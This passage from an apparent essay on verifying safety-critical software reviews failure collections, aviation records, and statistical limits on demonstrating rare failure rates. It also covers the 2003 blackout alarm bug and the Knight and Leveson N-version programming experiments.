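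With only 34 incidents, the true share attributed to specifications could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, even if the incidents were a random draw from all control-system failures. They were not. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats an analysis from 1995, and its main purpose is to raise awareness through cases in which people could have prevented "obvious defects". A selection made for that purpose will tend to leave out obscure cases. The incidents also cover control systems in general, not just software.

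*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines errors that engineers caught during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo, NASA's probes to the outer planets. Leveson gives the total as 387. Lutz classed 209 of them as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

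For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake caused it, and what in the way the project worked made that mistake likely. For example, a program might accept an impossible sensor reading because the hardware team never wrote down that the sensor could produce one, so the programmer did not know.

About half the safety-related errors, 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, were in functions that existed but did the wrong thing. In others, the program left out a necessary operation, often a check that its input was reasonable, or exchanged data wrongly with another component. Some had a wrong value in a condition or limit, and 73% of errors of this kind were safety-related, compared with 54% of all errors. A reviewer with little time could therefore reasonably start by checking these values.

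The usual human mistake was to misunderstand or overlook a requirement, and in nearly half of these safety-related cases nobody had written the requirement down. Errors in the exchange of data came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, rather than within them.

Unlike most collections, Lutz's study has a comparison group. Lutz compared the dangerous errors with the harmless ones from the same two projects and found that the dangerous errors came more often from inadequate requirements and the harmless ones more often from design. Her sample leaves out errors that programmers caught earlier, when they tested their own modules. Those tests often catch typing mistakes but usually miss misunderstood requirements, because the programmer writes the test with the same misunderstanding. Requirements errors therefore probably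 make up a smaller share of all errors than of Lutz's sample, but her sample is more useful for deciding what late checks should look for.

Prokop compiled 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Her team judged that additional code could have prevented 22 of them, or 40%. This category includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. They classed only 10 as traditional programming mistakes, and attributed none to a compiler, programming language or operating system.

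In 47 of the 55 incidents in Prokop's collection, the software produced wrong output, and it stopped or produced no output in only 8. Many systems have a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer when it stops responding. The timer would not detect wrong commands from a computer that is still responding, and Prokop's team thought a restart would have cleared the problem in only 4 of the 55 cases. Catching wrong output requires an independent safeguard that checks whether the output is sensible, which is much harder to build than a watchdog timer.

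HSE's 44%, Lutz's "nearly half" and Prokop's 40% measure different things, so they do not confirm one another. HSE counted failures by the stage of their primary cause, Lutz's figure covers only errors that involved recognising a requirement, and Prokop's team asked whether more code would have helped. The three studies point in the same direction, but little more can be concluded from them.

### When the specification is wrong

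A program that matches a wrong specification passes verification, as the one for the imaginary pedestrian crossing did. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a real example, although investigators could identify only the most likely cause.

The lander had a sensor in each of its three legs to detect the ground. The software had to shut down the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander could tip over. Engineers knew that the sensors typically gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, but the software requirements did not mention this, so the designers did not allow for it. The program probably registered the false signal as a landing. It switched off the engines when it started to use the sensor data, 40 metres above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second (about 80 kilometres an hour).

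A tester comparing the program with those requirements would have found nothing wrong. In a hazard analysis, someone lists the dangerous events, such as the engines stopping too early, and then looks for everything that could cause them. That person might well have found the false signal, because people on the project already knew about it. Leveson adds that specifications rarely state what software must *not* do, and that standards and industry practice often forbid such requirements. A requirement not to stop the engines above 12 metres would have been useful here.

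The lander is one of five spacecraft in Leveson's study. She compared the official accident reports, used outside sources where the reports had little about the software, and looked for recurring factors. She gives no percentages, which would mean little with five cases. She found complacency about software in all five, and in three of them people had ignored warning signs that the software was flawed.

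Not all of her cases came from errors in the specification. The Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit had a wrong constant in its software, which ordinary verification could have found. The independent verifiers checked the constant in the design, not the one engineers had loaded for the flight. The manufacturer's simulations didn't use the loaded value either, although the test facilities could have done so. The company contracted for independent verification didn't know how little one of its own divisions was checking.

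Engineers can also partly verify the specification itself. Naumchev, Meyer and colleagues (2017), in *AutoReq*, wrote the requirements for an aircraft's landing gear in a programming language and used a proof tool to check whether they were consistent. The tool uncovered an error in a published treatment of the same widely studied example. This kind of check can catch requirements that contradict one another, but it assumes that every statement about the outside world is true. If an engineer had specified that a leg sensor signals only on touchdown, the tool would have proved the Mars lander's logic correct.

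Naumchev and colleagues also cite an aerospace project in which 49% of the requirements errors were wrong facts about the world. If that project was typical, a proof that requirements are consistent would miss about half of their errors, which only validation could find. Lutz accordingly recommends that teams talk to one another informally, look for hazards early, and require the software to handle values that should never occur.

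### The record of certified aircraft software

Aviation is the main example of success. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in verification. Engineers certify the most critical programs on these aircraft at level A of DO-178C. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the methods behind this record are "quite elementary". Developers mainly review the code, analyse it with automatic tools and test it, with very little mathematical proof.

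Prokop's collection offers a rough check on Bloomfield and Rushby's claim. It has three entries on accidents involving airliners in service. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down after spikes in its sensor data, seriously injuring a crew member and 11 passengers. In 2012 a Red Wings Tupolev crashed after a landing in circumstances its designers had not anticipated, killing five of the eight crew. The third entry covers the two 737 MAX crashes. Prokop's team marked all three as cases of missing code and none as a programming mistake, which fits the claim.

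A fourth case fits less well. In 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed on a test flight, killing four people, because software parameters had gone missing during installation. The code was not wrong, and apparently neither was the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that a test flight is not part of the service record. They could also say that the specification should have required the software to refuse to run without its parameters. That may be true, but people can attribute almost any accident to a missing requirement afterwards, so the claim that all accidents of modern aircraft come from requirements is partly a matter of definition.

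Engineers also disagree about why the record is so good. Reviews and tests may remove nearly all coding errors, or some errors may remain and be caught by pilots or backup systems. Either way, coding errors would not cause crashes. Every modern airliner has a trained crew and protection against single faults as well as certified software, so nobody can use the accident record to separate their effects. Thomas's evidence that the strictest certification level brought no discernible drop in defects is a reason to doubt that the last and most expensive checks contribute much, but it is weaker evidence about the process as a whole. Careful development very probably helps, but it is unclear how much each additional level helps.

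A record of fatal accidents also omits faults that nearly caused one. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring passengers. On 28 November Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depended on. Regulators ordered airlines to fix thousands of A320-family aircraft before flying passengers again. Airlines fixed most of them by returning to an earlier version of the software. This suggests that a change had made the system worse at coping with corrupted data. Changes to a working system are the second most common cause in HSE's table.

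Airbus and the regulators found the problem after a single event and acted within a month, before anyone died. This strength of aviation depends on crews reporting what happened, investigators reading the recorded data, and a regulator who can ground a fleet. It has little to do with how deeply anyone verified the program beforehand.

### What the collections leave out

Collections of failures include some accidents because they are famous. Ariane 501 is in both Leveson's study and Prokop's, and Prokop also includes the Therac-25, the Patriot and the 737 MAX. Prokop's team looked for every incident with credible documentation, but because it worked for NASA, 31 of the 55 incidents involve spacecraft and only 8 involve aircraft. Prokop's percentages therefore describe well-documented space missions better than they do software in general.

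HSE knew about this problem. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002), in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, outlined a plan for a successor to *Out of control* that would cover many more incidents, supplied anonymously by companies. They wanted to test their method on typical incidents, because large ones are visible and get special handling.

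But even a complete list of incidents would leave out the number of systems that did not fail. Suppose a regulator records ten failures of one manufacturer's controllers and two of another's. If the first has sold 10,000 controllers and the second only 500, the second's failure rate is four times as high, at one in 250 compared with one in 1,000. Studies of causes need a similar comparison. Leveson found complacency in all five accidents she studied, but nobody has examined five successful missions of the same period in the same way, and their teams may have been just as complacent. Robotaxi operators, unusually, count the miles driven, so researchers can calculate crash rates, which a later section examines.

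The collections can help people decide what to check. But none of them compares thoroughly checked systems with similar, lightly checked ones, so they are not evidence that more checking lowers the failure rate.

Sorting the incidents takes judgement too. Prokop's team classed Ariane 501 as a programming mistake, whereas Naumchev and colleagues list it among problems with requirements. The Mars Climate Orbiter is harder to classify because there are three accounts of how the wrong units got into its ground software. The official report recommended training the programmers to follow the interface specification. According to the journalist James Oberg, the laboratory running the mission never specified the units. The developers said they had adapted an older program and didn't recognise the conversion factor because it was buried in an equation. The fault could count as an error in programming,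 specification or reuse, depending on which account one accepts. Bowell and colleagues accept that an engineer and a usability expert might give different causes for the same incident and both be right. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* revisits the quantitative studies and argues that people need to understand accidents qualitatively and in context.

Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. Before the Titan launch, a guidance engineer noticed that the rocket was not sensing the Earth's rotation. She left the manufacturer a voicemail and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The failure to follow this up is astonishing to a reader who knows the outcome, but nobody has counted how many odd readings engineers report before launches that go well. If there are hundreds, the people who received her message had less reason for alarm than the accident report suggests.

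Prokop's team tried to allow for hindsight by asking whether each project could reasonably have known about its problem in advance. They judged that it could not have in 9 of the 55 incidents, including the 737 MAX. But Boeing had its test pilot's ten-second simulator result from 2012. Prokop calls the category of unforeseeable problems highly subjective, and this example supports her, because how foreseeable an accident looks depends on which internal documents have been found.

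### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with two properties will have accidents however carefully people run them. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. The CrowdStrike update was tightly coupled in this sense because the file reached every customer at once.

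Leveson applies Perrow's idea to software, which she thinks lets engineers build systems too complex and too tightly coupled for anyone to control. She also thinks backups can make matters worse, since each one adds complexity. If Perrow is right, simplifying a dangerous system or building in delays may make it safer than another round of checks would. CrowdStrike loosened the coupling when it began to release content in stages. Perrow thought society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear weapons, because no organisation could make them safe enough.

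Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered by studying organisations that run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found people who trained constantly, reported small mistakes, checked one another's work and let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. Their view, known as high-reliability theory, is that good organisation can make up for much of the danger in a system's design. Unlike accident collections, which include only failures, these studies included only successful organisations, so they could not show whether others with the same habits had failed.

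Bloomfield and Rushby call the two views complementary. That seems right, because Perrow asks whether people can eliminate the risk entirely and the Berkeley group asks how far they can reduce it. Someone deciding how much to verify needs to answer the second question more often, but the first matters when a single failure would be intolerable.

Kroll and colleagues accept Perrow's point that failure is a normal behaviour of a system, but they call it a misconception that disasters are freak accidents arising from interactions nobody could foresee. In the cases they discuss, including the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor, they argue that people knew of the danger and that social, political and economic pressures kept the organisation from acting. Before the Challenger explosion in 1986, some teams at NASA and its contractors knew that cold could make a rubber seal fail.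 In the case of the 737 MAX, they blame business pressure. Boeing cited the success of a similar system on a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

Their argument relies on well-known disasters, where hindsight is strongest and investigators had the most documents to search. Prokop's count gives it some independent support, since her team judged that projects could reasonably have foreseen the problem in 46 of 55 incidents, but they also made that judgement after the fact. The weaker claim, that somebody in the organisation often knows, is easier to defend. The Titan engineer noticed the wrong readings before launch, and several Boeing employees knew about the ten-second simulator result.

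Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff, rewards for people who persistently look for problems, and an honest review after every near miss. They also warn that organisations can carry out risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk. This is a problem for any rule that requires more checks when the risk rating is higher. On the day of the Titan launch, the data that revealed the fault were already available, but it was nobody's job to look at them.

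## What testing can prove about rare failures

The most direct way to estimate a program's failure rate is to run it in realistic conditions and count its failures. Counts of past accidents do not give the rate for a particular program. Programs that control dangerous equipment usually fail so rarely that the count stays at zero, so engineers need to know how strongly a count of zero supports a low failure rate.

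### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. This chance gets smaller as the rate or the length of the test increases. If the program does get through T hours without failing, a rate that would have made this very unlikely is hard to believe. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5% chance:

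e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = 2.996, and λ is about 3/T.

If a system runs for T hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/T per hour. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would finish without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule works for a system that acts only when needed, replacing hours with the number of demands.

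To support the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a test has to run for 3 billion hours without a failure.

| Failure rate to support (per hour) | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | On one machine | On 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 342 years |
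| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

Running many copies at once makes the testing in the first row feasible, and the testing in the second row possible for a company willing to wait. But each copy needs its own realistic inputs, because 100 copies that process the same recording provide no more evidence than one.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) describes a result from work he published with Strigini in 1993. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The derivation assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before the test. After t hours without failure, the chance of surviving s more hours is then t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. A program that has run for a year without failing has a 50% chance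 of lasting one more year and a 10% chance of lasting nine more. To be 99.9% sure that a program will survive the next 1,000 hours, its users would need a record of 999,000 hours without failure.

### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether any statistical method could avoid such long tests. They considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They calculated the average wait for the first failure of a system that just met this target.

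| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such a system, and that a single failure is far too little data to tell a good system from a bad one.

Developers have more data than one final test, because they find and correct faults as they work. A reliability growth model uses the record of those corrections to predict how often the corrected program will fail. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. Over six stages of debugging, one program went from failing on 98% of its inputs to failing on about 0.08%. On average, each correction cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

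If that trend continued, the developers would reach the target after removing 23 faults. But each fault takes longer to find than the one before. If the program processed ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the wait ranged from tens of thousands to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a trend based on six faults would hold for the next 17, which nobody could check.

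Littlewood reports the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054. Almost twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Testers tend to find the faults that show up often, and the rest can be extremely rare. In data on large IBM systems that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand such faults would fail about every five years.

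Any correction may also introduce a new fault. Littlewood's cautious solution for safety-critical software is to treat the corrected program as a new one and count only the hours since the last change. This is strict, but it is hard to see what else would justify high confidence, since the earlier hours did not test the new code. Under this rule, a company that changes its software every month can never build up a long record.

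Engineers sometimes try to avoid long tests by running several separately written programs and comparing their answers. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that the programs might really fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, and a test lasting 100 years would most likely still show no joint failure. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by testing. (The next section describes experiments on whether such programs do fail independently.)

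### Three million hours before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. The blackout began in Ohio, where alarm software failed at the utility FirstEnergy, so its control room no longer got warnings when equipment changed state or went outside its limits.

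The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) explains the fault using interviews with GE Energy, which made the software. The Task Force gives the times.

1. Shortly after 14:14, two processes in the alarm software wrote to the same data at the same time and corrupted it. The alarm program went into an endless loop and raised no more alarms.
2. New events piled up. The main server failed at 14:41. The backup took over the alarm program in its stalled state, and failed 13 minutes later.
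3. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08. Their checks showed that every process was running, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked, and the operators did not report the problem to them until 15:42.
4. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and switched off. The operators had no alarms and believed the grid was healthy. When other organisations phoned to report trouble, they discounted the calls.

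The failures spread beyond Ohio a few minutes after 16:00.

The fault was a race condition that occurred only when two processes collided within a window of milliseconds. GE Energy's engineers needed about eight weeks to find it, although they knew that the program had failed and roughly when. They could reproduce it only by adding delays to the code. Mike Unum, a manager at the company, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours "in which nothing had ever exercised that bug".

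By the 3/T rule, three million hours without a failure from this fault support a rate of no more than one failure per million hours, or one every 114 years on a single system. But more than 100 utilities used the software, and 100 systems running all year accumulate about 877,000 hours. The record was therefore consistent with a failure somewhere about every 14 months. By Littlewood and Strigini's result, the 100 systems together had an even chance of running another three million hours without one, which would take them less than three and a half years.

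Even this bound is too optimistic, because it treats every hour of operation as an equally good test. The fault depended on an unusual combination of events and alarms, so a quiet night on a healthy grid hardly tested for it. The useful test hours were the far fewer ones in which a lot was going wrong.

The claim also covered only this one fault. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before in other ways. Losing the alarms affects an operator the same way whatever the cause, so the rate that mattered was for all such losses, and it was evidently higher.

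Unum doubted that more testing would have found the fault, and the arithmetic supports his view. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied in the same article that makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on building robust software. Both can be right, since programmers are more likely to find such a gap by reading the code than by testing, as with the British air traffic fault of 2026.

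A much simpler protection was also possible. The Task Force notes that an alarm system can warn operators when it stops working, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning. The rest of the control system kept collecting good data, so operators who knew about the failure could have checked the screens manually.

The software was only part of the cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the body responsible for the grid's reliability, rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blames decisions by people and organisations. FirstEnergy, for example, had not kept trees clear of its power lines. On an ordinary day, a stalled alarm program might have done no harm.

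### Deaths per mile

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at RAND, applied this kind of arithmetic to self-driving cars, using miles instead of hours. American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its automated cars do no worse, a maker would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

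Even a car twice as safe as a human driver would probably fail the test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so its chance of having none would be only 22%. One death wouldn't prove that the car is dangerous, but it would raise the distance needed for the same claim to about 435 million miles. The maker would also keep updating the software during the test, and by Littlewood's cautious rule each update would restart the mileage count from zero.

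Cars have an advantage over reactors and flight controls because less serious crashes are much more common than deaths. Researchers can measure the rate of these crashes with far fewer miles. A later section uses the millions of miles that robotaxis have now driven.

### Where testing can reach the target

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, who worked for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that engineers should still measure software reliability where they can. His main point is that leaving the reliability figure out of a calculation also does harm.

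His example is a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is 10⁻² and part C's is 10⁻⁵. Analysts often give the program an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the program and backup together seem almost certain to work, so all the effort goes into improving part C. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the pair fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as part C, and the company has spent its money on the wrong part. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 radiation machine used software probabilities of this kind, which drew its engineers' attention away from the software.

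Some programs are small enough to test completely. Ashmore describes one kind that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values, which gives 134 million possible inputs. His test equipment checked 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could test them all in under four hours. The 3/T rule is unnecessary here because no untested inputs remain. This works only if the program's result depends solely on its current inputs. If the program also remembers earlier inputs, or if its result depends on timing, as with FirstEnergy's alarms, the number of cases is far larger.

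Testing can show that a safety monitor never misses a dangerous state, even when the monitor has too many possible inputs to test them all. If only a few million of those inputs should make it shut the machine down, engineers can test all of those. They would still have to consider how often the monitor stops the machine for no reason.

Statistical testing works best for protection systems, because they act rarely and testers can simulate emergencies much faster than they occur. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computer system that shuts down the reactor. To claim with 99% confidence that such a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 46,000 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure. Assuming one real emergency a year, the same test would take 46,000 years without simulation. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of this size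 on the Sizewell software after the plant received its licence.

Ashmore disagrees with Butler and Finelli less than their papers' titles suggest. Ashmore accepts that real-time software, which has to respond continuously, would need 4.61 million hours of testing to show a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour with 99% confidence, and he calls this "stretching the bounds of plausibility". Butler and Finelli accept that testers can demonstrate even a one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months for a system that gets one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control program gets ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't speed up its testing enough to make this practical.

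### Software that has "proved itself" elsewhere

Companies often have a long record for a program they want to reuse, and some ask an assessor to accept the program as "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case. A client wants to run a level 3 safety function on an existing operating system, and has detailed logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. Level 3 of IEC 61508 requires 30 million hours for 95% confidence, so the client seems to have three times the evidence it needs.

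Ladkin and Littlewood reject this argument because the formula works only under conditions that such records rarely meet:

- The future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones.
- Somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure.
- The chance of failure must stay constant over time.
- Each run must start afresh, with no effects left over from earlier runs.

The inputs must be exactly the same as before, because even one new combination can cause failures that did not occur in past use. They give the example of control software with a maintenance mode, in which the software stops doing its normal job. A technician enters this mode with a special combination of inputs. The old users never sent that combination during operation, so it does not appear in the record. If the new equipment happens to send it every few weeks, the software will fail every few weeks,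 even though all its other inputs are the same as before.

Hidden dependencies can also invalidate the claim. One developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that a program did not use them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of testing in places with good GPS reception would have revealed this dependence.

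An operating system may run for months, and its behavior can depend on every input it has received since it started. Two runs almost never get the same sequence of inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood say they do not know how anyone could show that future sequences will match the old ones. A reactor protection system is much easier to assess, because it can return to the same starting state after each use.

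Few companies could meet these conditions perfectly, and an assessor might reasonably give some credit to a record that nearly does. But the assessor is then judging how similar the two uses are, and a figure such as "95% confidence" no longer describes the result. Ariane 5's navigation software had flown 57 times on Ariane 4, but it failed on the first Ariane 5 flight because the new rocket's horizontal velocity was higher.

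### Adding evidence from before the test

The 3/T rule uses only evidence from the test. Engineers usually know more than that, since they have also reviewed the design, analysed the code and perhaps proved parts of it correct. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. An assessor assigns a probability to each possibility before the test, then updates those probabilities using the result. Ladkin and Littlewood list several such studies, including one that combines operating records with evidence that a program may have no faults.

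Suppose engineers develop 1,000 programs so carefully that 900 have no dangerous fault, and each of the other 100 has a fault with a 50% chance of causing a failure in any given year. After one year, 50 programs have failed and 950 have a clean record. In the second year, 25 of those 950 fail. A program with one clean year therefore has a 97% chance of a second, compared with the 50% that Littlewood and Strigini calculated for a program about which nobody knew anything beforehand.

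An even chance of failing each year is close to the worst assumption for this example. Faults that cause failures more often would mostly have appeared in the first year, and those that cause them less often would mostly stay hidden in the second. The chance of a second clean year is therefore at least about 97% however often the faults cause failures, as long as 900 of the 1,000 programs have no fault. If only 500 had no fault, the chance would be about 83%.

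The 900 is hard to justify because it comes from the development process. Littlewood finds surprisingly little data on how reliable the products of any particular process are. Even good data would give only an average, and the program in question might be worse than average. He also cites a study that found physicists overconfident in their own estimates. So a Bayesian calculation is useful for making the assessor's opinion explicit and consistent, but it does not turn that opinion into a measurement.

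At Sizewell, the assessors had evidence from the development process, from testing and from an unusually large automatic analysis of the code. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. The experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and the plant's owners had to re-examine the wider safety case to show that this was enough.

Sizewell also has a second protection system, which is hard-wired and much simpler than the main one with its 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood uses the pair to show how a design can make a strong claim easier to support. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one contains any fault at all. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the main system did, the two would fail together no more than once in a million demands (1/10,000 × 1/100). Testing that claim directly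 would take three million demands without a failure for 95% confidence.

Multiplying is more reasonable here than it is for two complex programs, whose failures tend to coincide because both may fail on the same difficult emergency. The simple system either contains a fault or doesn't, whichever emergency occurs. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, warn that the estimates can still be linked, because the same expert may misjudge both systems for the same reason. They argue that this is less of a problem for missed deadlines if engineers measure the timing of one system and calculate the timing of the other. This still assumes that the deadlines are correct, and the 1 in 100 is meaningless if both systems follow the same wrong specification.

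### What "likelihood" means at the top ratings

Testing can measure the likelihood of failure when the target rate is moderate. A company can test a protection system on a few thousand simulated emergencies, or run 100 copies of a controller for four months, and report a failure rate with a known level of confidence. Nobody can do this for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour before the system enters service.

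Even after an airliner enters service, its record takes a very long time to become conclusive. If 5,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates 15 million hours a year and needs 200 years to reach 3 billion hours. After 30 years without a failure, its record would support a failure rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is impressive and fairly close to the target, but the evidence would have come from flights carrying passengers.

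DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of today's guidance for airliner software, found no trustworthy method of estimating how likely errors were to remain after verification. It therefore set no numerical requirement for software errors and prescribed development and checking activities instead. Littlewood complains that a reader can only assume these activities are enough to justify 10⁻⁹. He agrees that good practice is necessary, but sees no evidence that it is sufficient.

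He also distinguishes achieving a level of reliability from demonstrating it in advance. Engineers correctly predicted the excellent safety records of recent airliners, while the engineers of Ariane 5, who were no less competent, were wrong about their rocket. Before the first flight, an outsider would have had trouble telling which group would be right.

"Likelihood" means different things at different levels in the rule that checking should follow impact and likelihood. Near the bottom it can be a failure rate, while at the top it is an inference from the design and from how carefully people worked. An assessor who sees a figure like 10⁻⁹ for a program should ask which part of it comes from observation, and should not treat it as a reason to check the program less. The claim is stronger if the designers have divided it into parts that people can test or analyse separately, such as a main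 system that has passed 46,000 simulated emergencies and a backup simple enough to examine completely.

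## Experiments on verification methods and on human supervision

Nobody can measure a failure rate of one per billion hours before a system enters service, so engineers rely on the belief that more thorough verification makes failure rarer. Researchers can test this belief on programs that fail often enough for their failures to be counted. They can also test whether human supervision makes up for missing verification.

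### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If the programs fail independently, the method should have a very low failure rate. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

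Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar echoes and used 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a program that had passed several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

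The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. Most were more reliable than their programmers had estimated. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

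Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson give the average failure rate for majority votes among three programs in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The last row of the table is calculated from the failure counts of the 27 programs.

| System | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 700 |
| Majority of three, as measured | 40 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | About 1 |

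An engineer who assumed independence would have expected a failure rate about 40 times lower than the real one.

The programs failed together because different people had made similar mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one programmer allowed for only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults in the experiment involved at least two programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others.

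Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones. Shimeall and Leveson later compared ways of dealing with faults in eight programs and similarly found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that made programs fail together. This makes sense if test writers overlook the same cases as programmers.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They objected that classroom programmers working alone, with no common method and only 200 acceptance tests, did not represent serious development. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments. They admitted the comparison may be unfair, because the UCLA researchers may have picked harder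 test cases.

The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and that UCLA had not published a test for joint failures. They added that UCLA's specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for their own, and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ.

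Neither side had compared two development methods in a controlled experiment, so the claim that a stricter method would have removed the shared faults was a conjecture. The closest thing to a test was a NASA experiment, with one of the critics on the team, in which four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. Those programs also did not fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in development methods would do little to reduce these faults.

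One criticism has more merit than the reply suggested. If two of three programs are wrong in different ways, there is no majority, so the system produces no answer instead of a wrong one. Knight and Leveson count this as a failure, which is right for an aircraft that has to keep flying, but a train can stop. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red whenever the programs disagreed. If both programs gave different wrong answers, the trains would be delayed but still safe.

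Even a better result could not have shown that the method works for airliners, because joint failures there would be too rare for any practical test to detect.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Writing three versions of a program used to cost about three times as much as writing one. AI models have made extra versions cheap, so researchers are again studying whether the versions fail independently.

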